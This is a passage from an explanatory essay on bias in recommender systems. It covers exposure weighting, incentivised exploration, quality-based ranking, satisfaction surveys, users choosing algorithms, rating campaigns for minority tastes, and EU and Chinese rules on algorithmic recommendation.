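where the sum covers every click on the item. Each click on A counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each click on B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The estimates are therefore 45 × 1.11 / 100 = 50% for A and 8 × 10 / 100 = 80% for B.

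Weighting clicks this way makes the estimates noisier. One click fewer would lower A's estimate by about one percentage point and B's by ten. If each user had only a 1% chance of seeing B, a click on it would count as 100. If 80% of the people who saw B clicked, its estimate after 100 users would be 0% about 45% of the time, 100% about 36% of the time, and 200% or more the rest of the time. These estimates average 80%, but each one is too far off to be useful.

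Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise. With a cap of 5, B's estimate drops to 40% and A again ranks above B, so the cap also brings back some of the popularity bias.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues added such weights to matrix factorization in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). On the Yahoo music and Coat shopping data, where users had rated randomly chosen items, the weighted version predicted ratings better than the unweighted one. But many live systems always show the highest-scoring items. Without some randomness in what is shown, weighting can't correct for the items nobody saw, because they have no ratings to weight.

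Weighting also doesn't solve the pooling problem, because B's 80% is still an average over everyone who saw it. If a minority makes up a tenth of users, only about one of the ten people who saw B belongs to it, and one person's click is very weak evidence of a group's taste.

### Getting people to test what nobody has tried

An item without a record needs someone to try it, but people choosing for themselves have little reason to volunteer. They bear the loss if the item is bad, while most of the benefit goes to later users if it is good. Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014) that a system can get people to try such items by controlling what they know.

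This simplified example uses invented numbers. Users all have the same tastes and arrive one at a time. Option A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, so it averages 4. Option B has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it averages 3. The first user picks A, and the system learns what A is worth.

If the system publishes that value, the second user tries B only if A turned out to be worth 2. If A is worth 6, nobody ever tries B, even though a single test would leave one person 3 worse off on average and every later user 1.2 better off on average.

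Now suppose the system keeps A's value secret and only recommends. It sends the second user to B whenever A is worth 2, and also one time in three when A is worth 6. The user can't tell which case applies. Going to B gains 1 on average if A is worth 2 and loses 3 if A is worth 6. At these frequencies the expected gain and loss cancel out, so the user has no reason to refuse. By the third user, the system has often already tested B, which makes its advice valuable enough that it can send this user to B in all the cases where B is still untested.

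| Average value to each user | System publishes A's value | System only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second user | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Third user | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Every later user | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Exploration leaves the second and third users worse off by a combined 1.3 on average, compared with full disclosure. The gains to three later users are enough to make up for this. In the worst case, though, someone gets nothing from B when the system already had information showing that A was worth 6.

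*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) models recommendations for a newly released product. In the model, the best policy is to recommend the product to some users before the system has good evidence for it. Che and Hörner call this spamming. The system should spam very little right after the release, because users know it can't have collected much evidence yet. It can then spam more often, until its estimate of the product's quality falls low enough that it should stop.

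In these models, users understand the policy and would refuse a recommendation that wasn't worth following. Real users seem less careful. Nearly half of the participants in the charger experiments followed a recommendation to a visibly worse product. A service can therefore explore just by putting untested items on its lists, but users may end up with worse items without knowing it.

Identical tastes are the other big assumption. If only a tenth of users would enjoy B, random testing gives it to nine unsuitable people for every suitable one, and a system that averages their reactions will drop it. Testing B on people who seem likely to enjoy it wastes less and helps the minority directly, but requires some record of their tastes. Even untargeted exploration can pay off, though. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, mixing in random recommendations led users to accept more items overall. (Making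 the system randomly unavailable, as in Rafieian and Zuo's simulation, serves another purpose, which is to help users learn their own tastes.)

### Ranking by what people do after opening an item

Even with good data, the way items are displayed influences what people try. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordering items differently could prevent the accidental hits seen in the Music Lab experiments. The 1,621 participants were unpaid and recruited through Google ads. Each saw a list of ten science stories, opened one and decided whether to recommend it.

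The site split participants among 16 parallel worlds of about 100 people, with four worlds for each of four displays. A popularity ranking put the stories with the most recommendations first. A quality ranking instead used

quality = recommendations / number of readers

so a story with 14 recommendations from 20 readers (70%) would come above one with 100 recommendations from 200 readers (50%). Like inverse propensity weighting, this divides by exposure. In some worlds, participants also saw a bar beside each story showing how many recommendations it had compared with the leader.

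| Display | Top story's average share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking with bars | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality ranking with bars | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality ranking without bars | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random order without bars | 19% | 0.35 |

A different story won in each of the four worlds under the popularity ranking, and two of the winners were of relatively low quality. Under the quality ranking with bars, two stories of similar quality accounted for all four wins, and stories' shares varied significantly less between worlds. Some stories still became big hits, but they were more often the ones that readers liked.

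This probably works because the display mainly affects what people open. The top position got about 30% of clicks in random order and about 40% when there were bars. But neither a story's position nor the type of display detectably affected whether readers recommended it. People's behaviour after trying an item is therefore better evidence than their click on it.

The experiment probably overstates how well ranking by quality works. The site calculated quality from all 16 worlds combined, so all the quality-ranked worlds showed the same order at any given moment. That alone would make their results more alike. As Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge, a real service has only one history to learn from. Its estimates would be noisier, especially for stories with few readers, since a story with one reader and one recommendation has a perfect score.

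The quality score is also an average across everyone who opens a story, which limits how much the ranking can help a minority. If only enthusiasts open a niche story, its score will be high and it will rise to the top. Other readers then start opening it, many of them don't like it, and the score falls. Ranking by quality therefore shows the story to a wider audience, which ranking by popularity would never do, but only temporarily.

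### Asking people what they valued

If the choices themselves are mistaken, correcting for exposure doesn't help, and the system has to optimise for something other than clicks. YouTube has used surveys for this. Its engineer Cristos Goodrow explained in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to give videos they have watched one to five stars, and counts only videos with four or five stars as time well spent. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given. Goodrow's account includes no experiment showing how much better off viewers are.

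Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of target more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked Twitter users to judge posts from the site's engagement-based feed and from a chronological one. The engagement-based feed contained more angry and hostile political content, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers reordered posts by what users said they wanted, the feed showed less anger and hostility toward the other side. They caution that such a feed might show people more of what their own side thinks. Nobody used the reordered feed, so its effect on people over time is unknown.

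The main practical problem with surveys is that few viewers answer them. Estimating the share of viewers who valued a video to within about one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 answers. If one viewing in a thousand produces an answer, that requires ten million viewings, which only the most popular videos get. For other videos, the service has to rely on a model trained mostly on answers about popular ones, which can reintroduce popularity bias. People who answer surveys may also have different tastes from people who don't. Giving more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond can correct for some of this difference, but it makes the estimates noisier.

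### Letting users choose the algorithm

Another approach is to let users switch to a different recommendation system if they are unhappy with theirs. This only works if they can tell a good system from a bad one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this in an online experiment with 284 people.

To show how they felt about risk, each participant first named the lowest sure payment they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. They then chose repeatedly from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much that person should value them. The other, the platform algorithm, weighed that value against what the lottery would cost the platform. For a cautious person, it favoured safe lotteries with a low average payout.

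Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing only the names "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They picked the top lottery in 44.6% of rounds with the aligned algorithm and 21.3% with the platform algorithm, so they adapted to the difference. The platform algorithm still cost a risk-neutral participant about $0.57 a round, out of roughly $6. Decisions took about 18 seconds with either algorithm.

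Schleef then gave participants $1, which they could spend to raise their chance of getting one of the algorithms for ten more rounds. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average they spent $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm. Their spending had little to do with how much they had gained from it. Personal gain, time saved, attitude to risk and which algorithm had which label together explained only about 3% of the differences in spending.

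The price makes the low payments hard to interpret. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance from 50% to 100%, and only one of the ten rounds could count toward the payment. A participant who spent $1 would get back about $0.29 on average, so nobody could expect to make money by paying. Low payments could reflect either good arithmetic or poor judgement. It is more telling that the people who paid were not the ones with the most to gain. Users might do better if they could switch for free, and Schleef suggests testing whether information about the algorithms would help.

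Comparing algorithms is harder outside the laboratory. Schleef's participants tried both algorithms in succession and saw the exact odds of every option, whereas Cleo sees one home screen and never finds out what another system would have recommended.

### Rating for someone else's benefit

Users can also try to change what other people see. For example, readers on TikTok have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence others' feeds.

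Their model shows why this might work. Suppose 90 viewers rate a talent show 5 and a nature series 0, and 10 viewers do the opposite. The score matrix then has two layers, with strengths of 5 × √90 = 47.4 and 5 × √10 = 15.8. If the system can keep only layers stronger than 18, it drops the weaker one, loses all information about the 10 viewers' taste, and recommends the talent show to them.

Now 45 of the majority viewers rate the nature series 3, although they don't care for it. The second layer's strength rises to 20.2, so the system keeps it, and the 10 viewers get the nature series. The 45 still get the talent show because they rate it higher. If they had rated the nature series only 1, the second layer's strength would have reached 16.4 and the recommendations would not have changed.

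Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign succeeds if η is lower than every majority user's top rating and

α² < min(s², η²c + q) − η × √n × v

Here α is the strength a layer needs for the system to keep it, which must already exceed the strength of the minority's own layers. The c campaigners each give the niche item a rating of η, and q is the sum of the squared ratings from its real fans. The majority likes n items, its weakest layer has strength s, and v is the highest total rating the campaigners give any one of those items. The formula includes the last term because the campaigners' ratings also tie the niche item to their own favourites, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The condition is stricter than necessary, and the example with 45 campaigners works without meeting it.

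In the model, a campaign to promote a niche item helps that item's fans and gives nobody a worse recommendation. The platform also benefits because recommendations become more accurate and people interact with more items, even though the campaigners mean their ratings as a protest. But the calculation leaves out the time campaigners spend on things they don't enjoy, and the campaign helps only the fans of the item they choose to promote.

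Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign on Goodreads data, using a language model that recommends young-adult books. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the campaign involved 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, far more than most real campaigns could recruit. Anyone can also use the technique, so a publisher with enough fake accounts could promote a book that no minority wants.

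### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. A platform that offers several ways to order content must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the list appears. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests.

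Letting users turn off profiling protects their privacy, but it can push them further towards the majority's choice. TikTok announced in 2023 that European users who turned personalisation off would see videos that were popular in their area and around the world. This is close to the group-blind system in Ling and Ziani's theorem, which serves the majority while the minority bears the loss. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows avoids this problem, but a shop has no obvious equivalent.

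China's regulations on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, similarly require services to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels a service uses to target them. Control over labels could help a minority user more than an off switch, because they can correct their personal recommendations instead of giving them up.

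The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. It would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices and cover businesses' dealings with consumers both online and offline. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the main articles:

- Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour.
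- Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health or religion.
- Article 13 bans personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

The proposed EU law would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments first have to agree on it. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), published on December 1, describes it as still a proposal. Together with the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety, it would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in its binding provisions.

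According to media reports summarised by 张 (2026) in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, the EU draft would protect adults from addictive design mainly by letting them turn off features such as autoplay, rewards for using an app several days in a row, and notifications unrelated to their own activity. They could also turn off AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. The Commission estimates benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of the time people would save, and continuing costs to businesses of €678 million a year.

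*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The American think tank ITIF (2026) objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention.

However, people can be worse off without being clinically addicted. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, viewing a few items on impulse is enough to lower someone's utility. ITIF's objection is stronger when applied to enforcement, because long visits can mean either that people enjoy a service or that they can't stop using it. An off switch for autoplay removes the need to decide which is true, and people may find it easier to judge whether they want autoplay than whether a ranking suits them.

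Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a design that takes up people's time, even if they never pay.

### Harms that the rules miss

Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, offer a way to judge these laws. They accept that algorithms can benefit consumers by matching products to individual tastes, but not when consumers lack information. In a later book, *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2025) add that behavioural biases, such as unrealistic optimism or a focus on the short term, can also lead to serious harm.

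A recommendation system can cause this kind of harm without changing a price or deceiving anyone. Suppose a fitness app costs €40 and is worth €30 to everybody, because most people stop using it after a month. Realistic customers know this and don't buy it. Optimistic customers think it is worth €50, buy it, and lose €10 each. A system that learns from purchases will recommend the app to more optimists, because customers like them tend to buy it. It can do this from purchase patterns alone, without any concept of optimism.

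The proposed rule on personalised prices wouldn't apply, because everyone pays €40. The advertising rule wouldn't necessarily apply to adults either, if the system used no sensitive data. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include that ban. The general ban on manipulative interfaces might apply if a court decided that accurate recommendations of a bad purchase distort behaviour.

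Bar-Gill and colleagues favour well-designed disclosure, among other measures. The disclosure that Article 27 requires would help little here, because a customer who reads that the system considers "your past purchases and those of similar users" still doesn't know that most buyers abandon the app. Telling customers what share of earlier buyers were still using the app after three months would address their mistake.

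A user with minority tastes who has no bias and knows exactly what they like may still get a list that suits the majority, even from a company that wants only to please its users. A law against exploitation wouldn't apply, because nobody has exploited this person. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires a platform to correct its data for exposure, test neglected items or measure how well its lists serve people with unusual tastes. Article 27 also covers only platforms that distribute material from their users or from other sellers, and Article 38 covers only the largest of these platforms and search engines. A streaming service that shows only films it has licensed generally falls outside both articles, as does a shop that sells only its own stock.
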